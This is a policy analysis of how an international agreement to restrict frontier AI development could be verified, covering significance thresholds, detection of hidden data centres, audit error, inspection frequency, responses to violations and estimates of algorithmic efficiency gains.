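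This threshold would be hard to apply to secret research, because inspectors could not observe the improvement and the researchers themselves might not know its size until they had trained a large model with it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses qualitative terms instead. It would restrict work that could "significantly increase" the abilities of general-purpose models or "dramatically reduce" the computing they need, along with research on decentralised training and better AI chips. A technical body would decide which work met these descriptions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a workshop paper on how governments could check such rules, takes no position on where the boundary should be.

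The computing used in research is easier to measure than the improvement it produces. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to add up the computing used in its experiments and note the speed of the hardware. Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft agreement, and a colleague there has cited his results as grounds for pessimism about controlling research through chips alone.

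The table applies two of the draft's limits to his data. Training above 10^22 FLOP would need approval, and any cluster faster than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

| Test | Innovations with data | Innovations that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments used less than 10^22 FLOP in total | 36 | 24 | 67% |
| Hardware was no faster than 16 H100s | 23 | 15 | 65% |
| Both | 23 | 14 | 61% |

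The experiments behind the transformer took only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could repeat in a little over a day. A quarter of the 36 innovations needed negligible computing power. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors did not have to train a model to check the result. One team did, however, use hardware as fast as 485 H100s. The experiments for all 36 innovations took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, half as much as training DeepSeek-V3. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent utilisation could repeat them all in less than five days.

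These totals understate the computing power the research used. Barnett counted only experiments reported in the original papers, so he left out failed attempts, earlier work that the inventors built on, and most later tests on larger models. He had no access to the innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, and he did not cover reinforcement learning or other later stages of training. But the inventors had little reason to save computing power. Researchers under a cap could run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner, so the totals may still exceed what a careful violator would need.

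The two-thirds figure also describes older research better than recent research. The catalogue goes back to 2014, and seven of its eight entries from 2024 used more than 10^22 FLOP. Barnett found that the computing used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used a negligible amount. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use 10^24 FLOP on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and he thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. Part of the growth may reflect how many chips researchers had available, in which case a cap would slow them less than the trend implies.

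### Testing ideas at scale

A method that improves a small model may do little for a large one, so developers have to test it at increasing sizes before using it in a major training run. Some methods also give most of their benefit at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents extrapolated evidence that two such changes could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a rule for dividing computing power between model size and the amount of training data.

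Barnett's catalogue includes both the Chinchilla rule and the transformer. The experiments behind the Chinchilla rule took about 10^23 FLOP, ten times the draft's monitoring limit, whereas inventing the transformer took almost no computing power. A small secret project might therefore have discovered the transformer, but it would have needed far more computing power to learn how valuable it was and to benefit from it.

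MIRI's draft tries to exploit this need for large tests. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit the code and data in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list, which would initially contain the major known methods. An unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence of forbidden research.

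Had the approved list existed earlier, it would have caught at most 12 of Barnett's 36 innovations. It also works only on monitored chips. Experiments for the most demanding of the 36, a method that trains a model to predict several words at once, used 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could repeat them in 27 hours. The list would therefore hamper a government with a hidden cluster much less than researchers without one. For such a government, the number of hidden chips remains the more useful threshold.

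Some agreements would delay large training runs without restricting research. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that unused methods would then accumulate. Models could improve suddenly once training resumed, or another country could steal the methods before then. If research during the delay made training ten times more efficient, it would not break the agreement, but a significance threshold set beforehand would be ten times too high.

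### Counting researchers

MIRI also proposes monitoring AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. The draft suggests that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside companies that used to develop AI. It cites as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which found peaceful work for Soviet nuclear scientists so that they would not sell their skills.

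With such a system, the threshold could be the number of researchers whose work nobody can account for. A member of MIRI's governance team guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped working, progress on algorithms might fall to a third of its current rate. If that guess is right, several hundred of them moving into secret work would clearly be significant, while two or three might be tolerable.

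Researchers are much less alike than chips, and a group of three might include the one with the decisive idea. A third of progress would come from people outside the top 500 researchers, and Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They concede that a project on an alternative kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. A small group is also less likely to include a whistleblower. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

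Headcount becomes an even weaker measure when AI systems do part of the research. A threshold based on the number of researchers would then have to include the computing power available to run those systems, which again means counting chips.

### Starting from someone else's model

A violator can avoid most of the computation needed for training by starting with a model that is already trained. The easiest way is to download an open-weight model and train it further. MIRI's draft would limit this further training to 10^23 FLOP.

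Further training of an existing model is the low-compute violation that a FLOP limit suits best, because it still takes chips and time. At 40 per cent utilisation, 29 H100-equivalents would take 100 days to reach a limit of 10^23 FLOP. But the same amount of training can have very different effects, depending on the data and on what the model could already do. It might teach a model to write in another language or make it much better at planning cyberattacks. Nobody has shown that 10^23 FLOP separates harmless changes from dangerous ones. A monitor who discovered a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP could prove a breach, but would need to test the resulting model to know whether the breach was significant.

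Another way is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often do this legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), saying they had extracted billions of tokens. Both documents describe large savings in time and money but don't quantify them.

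Learning from that many exchanges takes little computing power. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would contain 32 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token, so training a model with 100 billion active weights on them once would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is a fifth of the draft's limit on further training, and sixteen H100s could do it in five weeks.

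An agreement could instead set its threshold as a number of exchanges with the stronger model, which the company that owns the model can count. But a few thousand worked solutions to hard problems might teach the weaker model more than a million casual conversations. Aguirre's proposal is flawed because it adds the stronger model's training compute to the weaker model's total, however few exchanges took place. A model distilled from GPT-6 Astra would start close to his limit of 10^27 FLOP whether it had learned from 16 million exchanges or a hundred.

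The gap between the two models is a better guide to what the violator gains. By the relative measure, distillation mostly helps a country that is behind, because it narrows the leader's advantage but is unlikely by itself to put the copier ahead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. By the absolute measure, the gap matters less than what the new model can do and who controls it. Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop users from getting help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

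Stealing the weights gives the violator the model without any training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, about the capacity of a portable drive. Someone who stole GPT-6 Astra would have the product of the largest known training run. A dangerous model's files need not be larger than a harmless one's, so Krass's working rule that more important violations are harder to hide fails here.

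The seriousness of a model's theft shouldn't be measured by the number of copies taken, because a thief with one copy can make more. Negotiators could only decide which models were too important to lose and treat the theft of any of them as significant. In a race, the thief would catch up with the victim and could then use its own chips to pull ahead. If the agreement was meant to stop a dangerous ability from spreading, the first stolen copy would already have defeated that purpose.

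### Misreported work in declared data centres

Monitors know how many declared chips there are but may be wrong about what they are used for, so they have to audit the computing work as well as count the chips.

Larsen and Dean's plan would cap the share of computing that a company spends on making its models more capable, and they describe how such an audit could work. The company would log who ran each job on its chips, how many chip-hours it took and what code or data it used. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into categories, and an independent auditor would check the result. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean admit that the line between the categories is hard to define, so some of the error could arise without dishonesty.

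Larsen and Dean consider this basic method too weak to verify a slowdown. In November 2026 they argued that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. This figure is a projection for a system that nobody has built yet, and they give it without saying what it is a share of. The natural reading is 6 per cent of a company's total chip time, since the disclosures divide up that total.

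Suppose a developer has two million H100-equivalents, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025. An error of 6 per cent would then cover:

2,000,000 × 0.06 = 120,000 H100-equivalents

That is 12 times the smallest secret cluster considered earlier and more than many hypothetical hidden sites would hold. In 100 days these chips could match the run that trained Grok 3. If the 6 per cent instead referred only to computing classed as capabilities research, the error would be 18,000 H100-equivalents, since that category would contain 300,000 under a 15 per cent cap. Negotiators would need to know which meaning applied before relying on the figure.

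On the larger reading, the effect depends on how much research the agreement allows. The next table assumes the developer uses the whole margin of error for extra research. The 64 per cent share comes from Larsen and Dean's example of an unrestricted company. The 5 per cent share is the most that would remain under a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to reserve 70 per cent of computing for customers and 25 per cent for safety work that the company must publish. As before, progress might rise in proportion to computing or only with its square root.

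| Share allowed for capabilities research | H100-equivalents allowed | Increase from 120,000 more | Lead after a year if progress is proportional | Lead if progress follows the square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 1.28 million | 9% | 1.1 months | 0.5 months |
| 15% | 300,000 | 40% | 4.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 5% | 100,000 | 120% | 14.4 months | 5.8 months |
| None | 0 | – | No lawful research to compare | No lawful research to compare |

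The leads are in months of research at the permitted pace, so a month in the third row represents less progress than a month in the first. For negotiators who could tolerate a three-month lead, an error of 6 per cent under the 15 per cent cap would be acceptable if progress follows the square root of computing power, but too large if progress is proportional to computing power.

The error would be too large for a halt on either assumption. The 120,000 H100-equivalents would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore allows no fixed margin of error. It requires the operator to switch off a group of chips if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about what the chips are being used for.

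## Whether a violation of that size would be found in time

On the estimates so far, a significant secret training run could need as few as 2,900 H100-equivalents for 100 days, if the violator had excellent methods, or more than 290,000 in a race without a cap. Whether monitoring is good enough depends on how small a site within that range monitors could detect, and how early they would find it.

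### The detection floor

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided nobody had disguised them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts, and smaller sites are much harder to detect. They cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

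The size of the smallest data centre that can be detected depends mainly on cooling. A 10-megawatt data centre usually sheds its heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Its building may cover just 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd from above. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same sort of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

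Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. A data centre draws steady power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low. Monitors would have to distinguish these from smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. At 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of American businesses have loads of a similar size.

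The figure of 10 megawatts comes from a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that judges from satellite images whether a building is a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). They do not state how many larger sites the sample contained. If there were ten, a program that recognises only three-quarters of such sites would still have a 6 per cent chance of recognising all of them. With 50 sites, that chance would be less than one in a million.

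Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites in general, because a program that recognised half of them would miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's detection threshold could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts but does not establish the smallest site anyone could detect. Intelligence agencies may do better, and there is little research on how much deliberate concealment would help a violator.

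Monitors would have to search a whole country, but a classifier can only judge the images it receives. If the country had a million commercial buildings and the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have a thousand false leads. Public searches have concentrated on large sites, and in August 2026 Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 of them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing. According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a site just under 100 megawatts could hold more than 70,000 of them.

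A floor measured in megawatts also corresponds to more computing as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by late 2028. Ten megawatts would support about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the first ratio and 23,000 at the second. A violator gains from this only if it can get the newer chips, because chips it hid in 2026 will use as much power in 2028 as before.

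Supporters and opponents of an agreement will probably draw different conclusions from being told that hidden sites "cannot be ruled out". Daley describes a similar dispute over a nuclear test ban. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and on the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a ban stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way. Daley wants governments, AI laboratories and chip makers to test together what monitoring systems can detect, and how quickly, before negotiating positions harden. The scientists who did this for nuclear tests took two decades, which he thinks is far too slow for AI.

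### What chip tracking, inspections and whistleblowers add

Chip records can put an upper limit on the size of a hidden site even if they don't show where it is. Today's records set only a loose limit. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, which would be over a million chips if they were all H100s. However, monitors under an agreement would have more help from both governments than American customs officers have had.

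Inspections are most useful where monitors already have a lead. If inspectors made 100 random visits a year to 10,000 candidate buildings, they would have a 1 per cent chance of visiting the right one that year. If satellite images and power records narrowed the list to 200, the chance would be 50 per cent. Baker and colleagues recommend combining images and public information with visits to suspect sites. They also say that documents from data-centre suppliers could reveal hidden sites, and that inspectors could check declared data centres for hidden rooms. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes rules under which the United States and China could order inspections at random or on suspicion.

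Spreading training over many small sites would make any method that looks for one large building less effective, but it would also involve more places and people that could expose the project.

Whistleblowers can reveal a site that looks ordinary from outside. MIRI proposes incentives and legal protection for researchers who report secret work, and Scher and Thiergart think human sources, including spies and official interviews, could be ready within a year. If each insider independently has a 1 per cent chance of talking in any year:

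chance that someone talks = 1 − 0.99^(insiders × years)

| Insiders | Over 100 days | Over one year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| 100 | 24% | 63% | 95% |
| 500 | 75% | 99% | Over 99% |

The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them, and a report might not reach anyone who could act on it. Nobody has good figures for these methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* ranks 28 mechanisms, including ways of finding covert projects, by an informal judgment of their costs and benefits.

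Several weak methods can work well together if they fail for different reasons. If images have a 50 per cent chance of revealing a site, power records 40 per cent and human sources 30 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 79%

A government that deliberately hides a site will try to defeat all three at once, so the real figure would probably be lower.

### Comparing the floor with the sizes that matter

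The next table compares Koopmanschap and Barten's results with the significant violation sizes estimated earlier. It assumes 40 per cent utilisation and 2026 methods.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | If nobody disguises the site | If a government hides it | Likely significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 × 10^23 | Monitors would probably miss it | Monitors would probably miss it | Too small to matter |
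| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Hard to find | Harder still | Breaks MIRI's limit of 10^24, but probably too small to matter |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | Mostly detectable | Cannot be ruled out | A nine-month lead over a cap of 10^25 if older models are gone; perhaps a dangerous ability |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but not ruled out | Significant under a low cap, and perhaps in an uncapped race |
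| 500,000 | 1.7 × 10^27 | Detectable | Probably harder to hide than 100,000 | Significant under almost any agreement |

Brown's double bind works best for an agreement that leaves training uncapped. A violator whose methods were no better than its rivals' might need 290,000 H100-equivalents to surprise them, roughly three times the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider difficult to hide. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the significant sizes range from 6,500 to 14,500 H100-equivalents. The smallest undisguised site that monitors would be likely to find falls within that range, so a disguised one could well escape detection. If the parties fear an ability that is dangerous in anyone's hands, 2,900 H100-equivalents might be significant, and monitors would probably miss a site that small even if it were undisguised.

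These comparisons hold only for a run of 100 days. A site with 5,000 H100-equivalents, half the detection floor, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 19 months. A detection floor measured in chips therefore does not limit training compute unless monitors can also limit how long a site stays hidden. A violator might not need a hidden site, because the audits that Larsen and Dean propose could misclassify the work of 120,000 H100-equivalents at a large declared company.

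### From diverted chips to a copied model

A covert project may start before the agreement does. A comment on *additional research for plan a* quotes the AI Futures Project's assumption that China would begin diverting chips a year in advance. The group estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. American analysts might therefore suspect a diversion long before they could prove it.

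Monitors could next detect a covert site during construction. Gigawatt-scale data centres take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to Epoch AI figures in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). These centres use about a hundred times the power of the smallest site that monitors would reliably find, so a covert site would probably take less time. Epoch AI uses satellite images to date when land is cleared, roofs are added and construction ends, and looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. A project that used an existing building would show fewer of these signs.

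Once training ends, there is almost no time left to contain the model, because copying a terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit connection takes less than 15 minutes. In the example below, a government starts fitting out a secret site in month 0 and switches on the chips in month 12. It experiments for six months, then trains a model for 100 days, finishing in month 21. Its armed forces need another six months to put the model to use.

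| When monitors find the project | Time before anyone can copy the finished model | Time before the armed forces can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6, during construction | 15 months | 21 months |
| Month 12, when the chips start running | 9 months | 15 months |
| Month 15, during experiments | 6 months | 12 months |
| Halfway through training | 50 days | Nearly 8 months |
| A month after training ends | None | 5 months |

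By Daley's standard, the discovery in the last row provides information but no warning. That is clearly right under the absolute measure. But governments that fear only a military lead would still have five months to change their defences or train their own model. They would have no time if the violator could use the model at once, for instance to attack computer networks.

### How often monitors would have to look

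An annual check has only a 27 per cent chance of falling within a 100-day run that starts on a random date. A violator who knew the date of the check could begin the day after it and finish almost nine months before the next one.

The following table assumes that each check has a 50% chance of noticing a run in progress, and that missing it once does not make missing it again more likely. In the last column, the other country needs 45 days to respond, so monitors must find the run by day 55.

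| Time between checks | Chance of finding the run before it ends | Chance of finding it with 45 days left |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 14% | 8% |
| Three months | 52% | 30% |
| One month | 90% | 71% |
| One week | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Monthly checks are much better, but they still leave a 29 per cent chance of finding the run too late or not at all. A government that wanted 90 per cent confidence would need to check about every two weeks, or find a more reliable method.

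The assumption that checks are independent is reasonable for declared data centres, where auditors can examine different jobs each time, but much less so for a hidden site. A program that misclassified a building as a warehouse in January will probably do so again in February, unless something about the building has changed. More frequent images would help most during construction, when the site is still changing. After that, monitors would gain more from a different kind of evidence, such as a new informant or a shipment that does not match its paperwork.

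Smuggling cases suggest that investigations can take much longer than a training run. In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors took about ten months to bring charges. Investigators may have known much earlier, and a criminal charge requires stronger proof than a diplomatic protest. But ten months is long enough for three consecutive 100-day runs.

### Which responses could still deny the advantage

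Koopmanschap and Barten analyse detection but not the response to it. The main responses are to resume development, impose sanctions or disable the site, and each requires different evidence. A country can resume its own development once it is confident that someone is cheating. To organise sanctions, it must convince other governments. To disable a site, it must know where the site is, so records showing that 100,000 chips are missing would not be enough.

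Resuming development is a suitable response when an agreement is meant to keep rivals level. A country with a million declared H100-equivalents could repeat the 100-day run of a 100,000-chip project in ten days. Preparing for that run would take longer, because the country would have to reassemble its researchers, some of whom might have spent years in other work, and reproduce any methods the violator had discovered. If this took six months, resuming development could counter a lead that took a year to become useful but would come too late for one that took a month. Survivable nuclear forces might limit what the violator could do with its lead in the meantime.

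Sanctions work mainly by deterring a violation beforehand. A government that weighs gains against losses will be deterred if:

penalty > gain × (chance of escaping detection ÷ chance of detection)

To deter a violation, the penalty must be more than 2.3 times the gain if the chance of detection is 30 per cent, but only more than a ninth of the gain if the chance is 90 per cent. No trade penalty would deter a government that expected success to bring permanent dominance, unless it was almost certain to be caught before it succeeded.

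Sanctions are unlikely to stop a training run already under way. Penalties that rise in steps, as Daley proposes, take time to work. Suppose a monthly check raises an alarm on day 30 of a 100-day run, inspectors need two weeks to gain access and two more to confirm their findings, and governments take a month to agree on a penalty. By then it is day 88, and the remaining 12 days of training are too few for increasing pressure to have much effect. Daley's rapid challenge process would shorten the first two delays. The parties could also agree in advance that any disputed run must stop while they argue about it, which would work in a declared data centre but not at a site whose existence the government denies.

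Disabling a site can prevent a dangerous model if it happens before the developer copies the weights. After that, the model can run on other chips, and it needs far fewer than were used to train it. Scher and colleagues would try diplomacy and sanctions first, which assumes the project is slow enough to leave time for all three. Methods of disabling a site range from cyberattacks to air strikes, and striking a nuclear-armed country could start a war. A member of MIRI's governance team expects that leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would accept that risk. Leaders who were less sure might hesitate, and a violator could exploit their doubts.

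In AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, countries deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could expect to lose its computing power in a conflict. The threat could deter a violator even if nobody knew where its hidden chips were, because its declared data centres would be at risk. But carrying out the threat would not stop the secret run. If both sides destroyed each other's declared chips, a hidden stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents might become the largest in the world.

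### Slow projects and a supervised comparison

A project that has to make its own discoveries gives monitors much longer to find it. A secret project working at 26 per cent of a leading company's speed, as calculated earlier, would need almost four years to make the progress that the company makes in one. If monitors had a 20 per cent chance of finding the project each year, they would have a 59 per cent chance of finding it within four years and an 89 per cent chance within ten. These figures may be too optimistic, because a site that escapes notice for the first few years may be one that the monitors' methods cannot detect.

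In *AI 2040*, a covert project would take over ten years to do what a leading company could do in about one. A co-author told a reader that this is because the project has far fewer chips than its rivals, which use about half of the world's stock for AI research. The co-author thought monitors would very probably find a project that size. By 2040, the scenario's governments are very confident that no covert project exists, because they have better tools, such as lie detectors and ways to verify computing without exposing secrets. Without those tools, a slow project would keep most of the time it gained.

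A violator that only wants to repeat known methods can skip the years of research and go straight to the 100-day run. Monitoring adequate against a ten-year research programme could be much too slow to catch that run. The warning time an agreement needs therefore depends on the fastest significant violation, even if most covert projects would be slow.

During a long halt, governments would also become less sure how far a secret project might have got. A member of MIRI's governance team discusses a proposal for international authorities to run a closely supervised "shadow" project, with only as many chips as they thought a violator might have, and watch how quickly it advanced. If the shadow project took three years to approach a dangerous ability, governments that discovered a similar covert project after one year could estimate that they had about two years left.

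The author objects that the shadow project would itself develop the technology the agreement is meant to stop. The author thinks this work would carry a substantial risk of losing control, and if international supervision could make it safe, there would be less need for a halt. But the author also compares the idea to the security practice of attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses, and worries about knowing nothing of a rival's progress for decades. The post leaves the choice to negotiators.

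Choosing the size of the shadow project would also be difficult. The same author's guess at how many chips would escape monitoring spans a fiftyfold range. A shadow project at the lower end might be far smaller than a real one. One at the upper end could involve a record training run, and the authorities would then have to protect the resulting model from theft.

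## Keeping the threshold valid as algorithms improve

In 100 days, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can perform 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If a dangerous ability takes 10^27 FLOP to train in 2026, the site is far too small to produce it. Once better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of 29, the same chips will be enough. A significance threshold in FLOP therefore goes out of date, and negotiators need to estimate how soon.

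### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose an ability needs C₀ FLOP today and algorithmic efficiency improves *g*-fold a year. After *t* years, the ability needs only:

C₀ ÷ g^t

Let H be the largest run that an undetected site can complete. A violator can train the ability in secret once the requirement has fallen to H, which takes:

t = ln(C₀ ÷ H) ÷ ln g

The table sets C₀ at 10^27 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra took, and assumes 100-day runs.

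| Efficiency gain per year | Years until 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents are enough (H = 3.5 × 10^25) | Years until 100,000 are enough (H = 3.5 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 3-fold | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 5-fold | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 10-fold | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If the ability needs only 10^26 FLOP today, the last column applies to the smaller site.

If the smaller site trains for a year instead of 100 days, it can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which shortens the wait from the 3.1 years in the table to 1.9. Better hardware would also shorten it. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year, so a violator that could keep replacing its chips at constant cost would wait about 2.5 years instead of 3.1. Controls on new chips would prevent this. If lawful developers kept their methods secret, a violator that learned of each one a year late would have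 to wait a year longer.

Daley warns that rising efficiency could let a training run that obeys the rules produce the outcome they were written to prevent. Replacing H in the formula with the legal limit gives a deadline for this second risk. At g = 3, a developer could train the 10^27 ability after 2.1 years under a cap of 10^26, or after 4.2 years under a cap of 10^25. Under the 10^26 cap, lawful training would become dangerous a year before the hidden site did.

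### Measurements of training efficiency

Most discussions start from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It fitted a statistical model to the results of language models published between 2012 and 2023, to separate the effect of newer methods from that of larger models and more data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools several such estimates, reports that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months across the 231 models in the 2024 paper. That makes *g* about 2.7, with a 95 per cent range of 1.8 to 6.3. Image recognition improved at nearly the same rate, with a halving time of nine months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relied on a 2024 study for its range of 2 to 6. Data that end in 2023 exclude models that reason at length, and one later estimate equates the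 switch to such models with a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, traces the sources of the gains by retraining old models. It accounts for a 3,360-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with the 22,000-fold total that Ho and colleagues found. It also cites an argument that the larger total is about ten times too high, because the models with the best methods also tended to be the biggest.

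Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two multiply, the total gain is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. A covert project could download the public datasets but would have to steal or recreate the private ones.

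*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead compares finished models. It looks for later models that match an earlier one with less compute, and for ones that do better with about the same compute. Comparisons between individual models can be badly misleading. If a model needs a fifth of the compute to match one released a month earlier, the implied annual gain is 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. The paper warns against reading such a jump as algorithmic progress.

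All of these figures leave out some or all of the gains made after pretraining. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improvements add a further threefold gain each year. Multiplied by a threefold gain in pretraining, this gives a ninefold yearly gain, close to the "10x/year" from rumours about AI companies that Davidson (2026) mentions in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

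| Basis of the estimate | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical fit to published models (Ho and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Experiments, extrapolated to larger runs (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Retraining with each year's recipe and data (Patel and Han) | 2019–2025 | 1.9 |
| Pretraining plus Anthropic's informal figure for later stages | Early 2025 | About 9 |
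| Company rumours (Davidson) | 2026 | 10 |

For pretraining, the published measurements support a value of 2 to 3. The evidence for 10 is an informal estimate and a rumour, but the companies behind them know far more about current methods than anyone working from published models. A negotiator who plans on 3 should therefore at least check what would happen if the value were 10.

### Why price is a poor guide

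The price of using AI falls much faster than the cost of training it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites yearly falls of 9-fold to 900-fold in the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score. Under the formula with g = 900, a 10,000-chip site would be sufficient within six months.

Much of the fall in prices has nothing to do with training efficiency, because prices also reflect cheaper hardware and companies' pricing decisions. One estimate of the algorithmic gain, which excludes the effect of hardware, is 3.2-fold a year (90 per cent range 1.5 to 6.8) for open-weight models on a test of graduate-level science questions. Even that figure measures the efficiency of running models rather than training them.

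A developer can also make a model cheaper to run by training it for longer. Cutting the compute per answer tenfold this way takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Negotiators could therefore use falling prices to revise a limit on running models, but should not use them to revise a limit on training.

### What happened to pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not trained on. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

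Multiplying *g* by seven would be wrong, because loss also falls when a developer trains with more compute. A rough calculation suggests that the earlier period was unusually slow. Suppose that loss falls by the same amount each time effective compute (actual compute multiplied by efficiency) grows tenfold. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year, from five times the compute and three times the efficiency, a loss falling seven times as fast would imply growth of 15^7, or about 170 million-fold, a year. Either effective compute had grown much less than 15-fold a year before 2026, or its relation to loss is less simple than assumed here.

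gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong, argues for slow growth followed by a burst. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated methods together and then trained on larger clusters. gw offers this as the explanation to beat and does not claim to have proved it.

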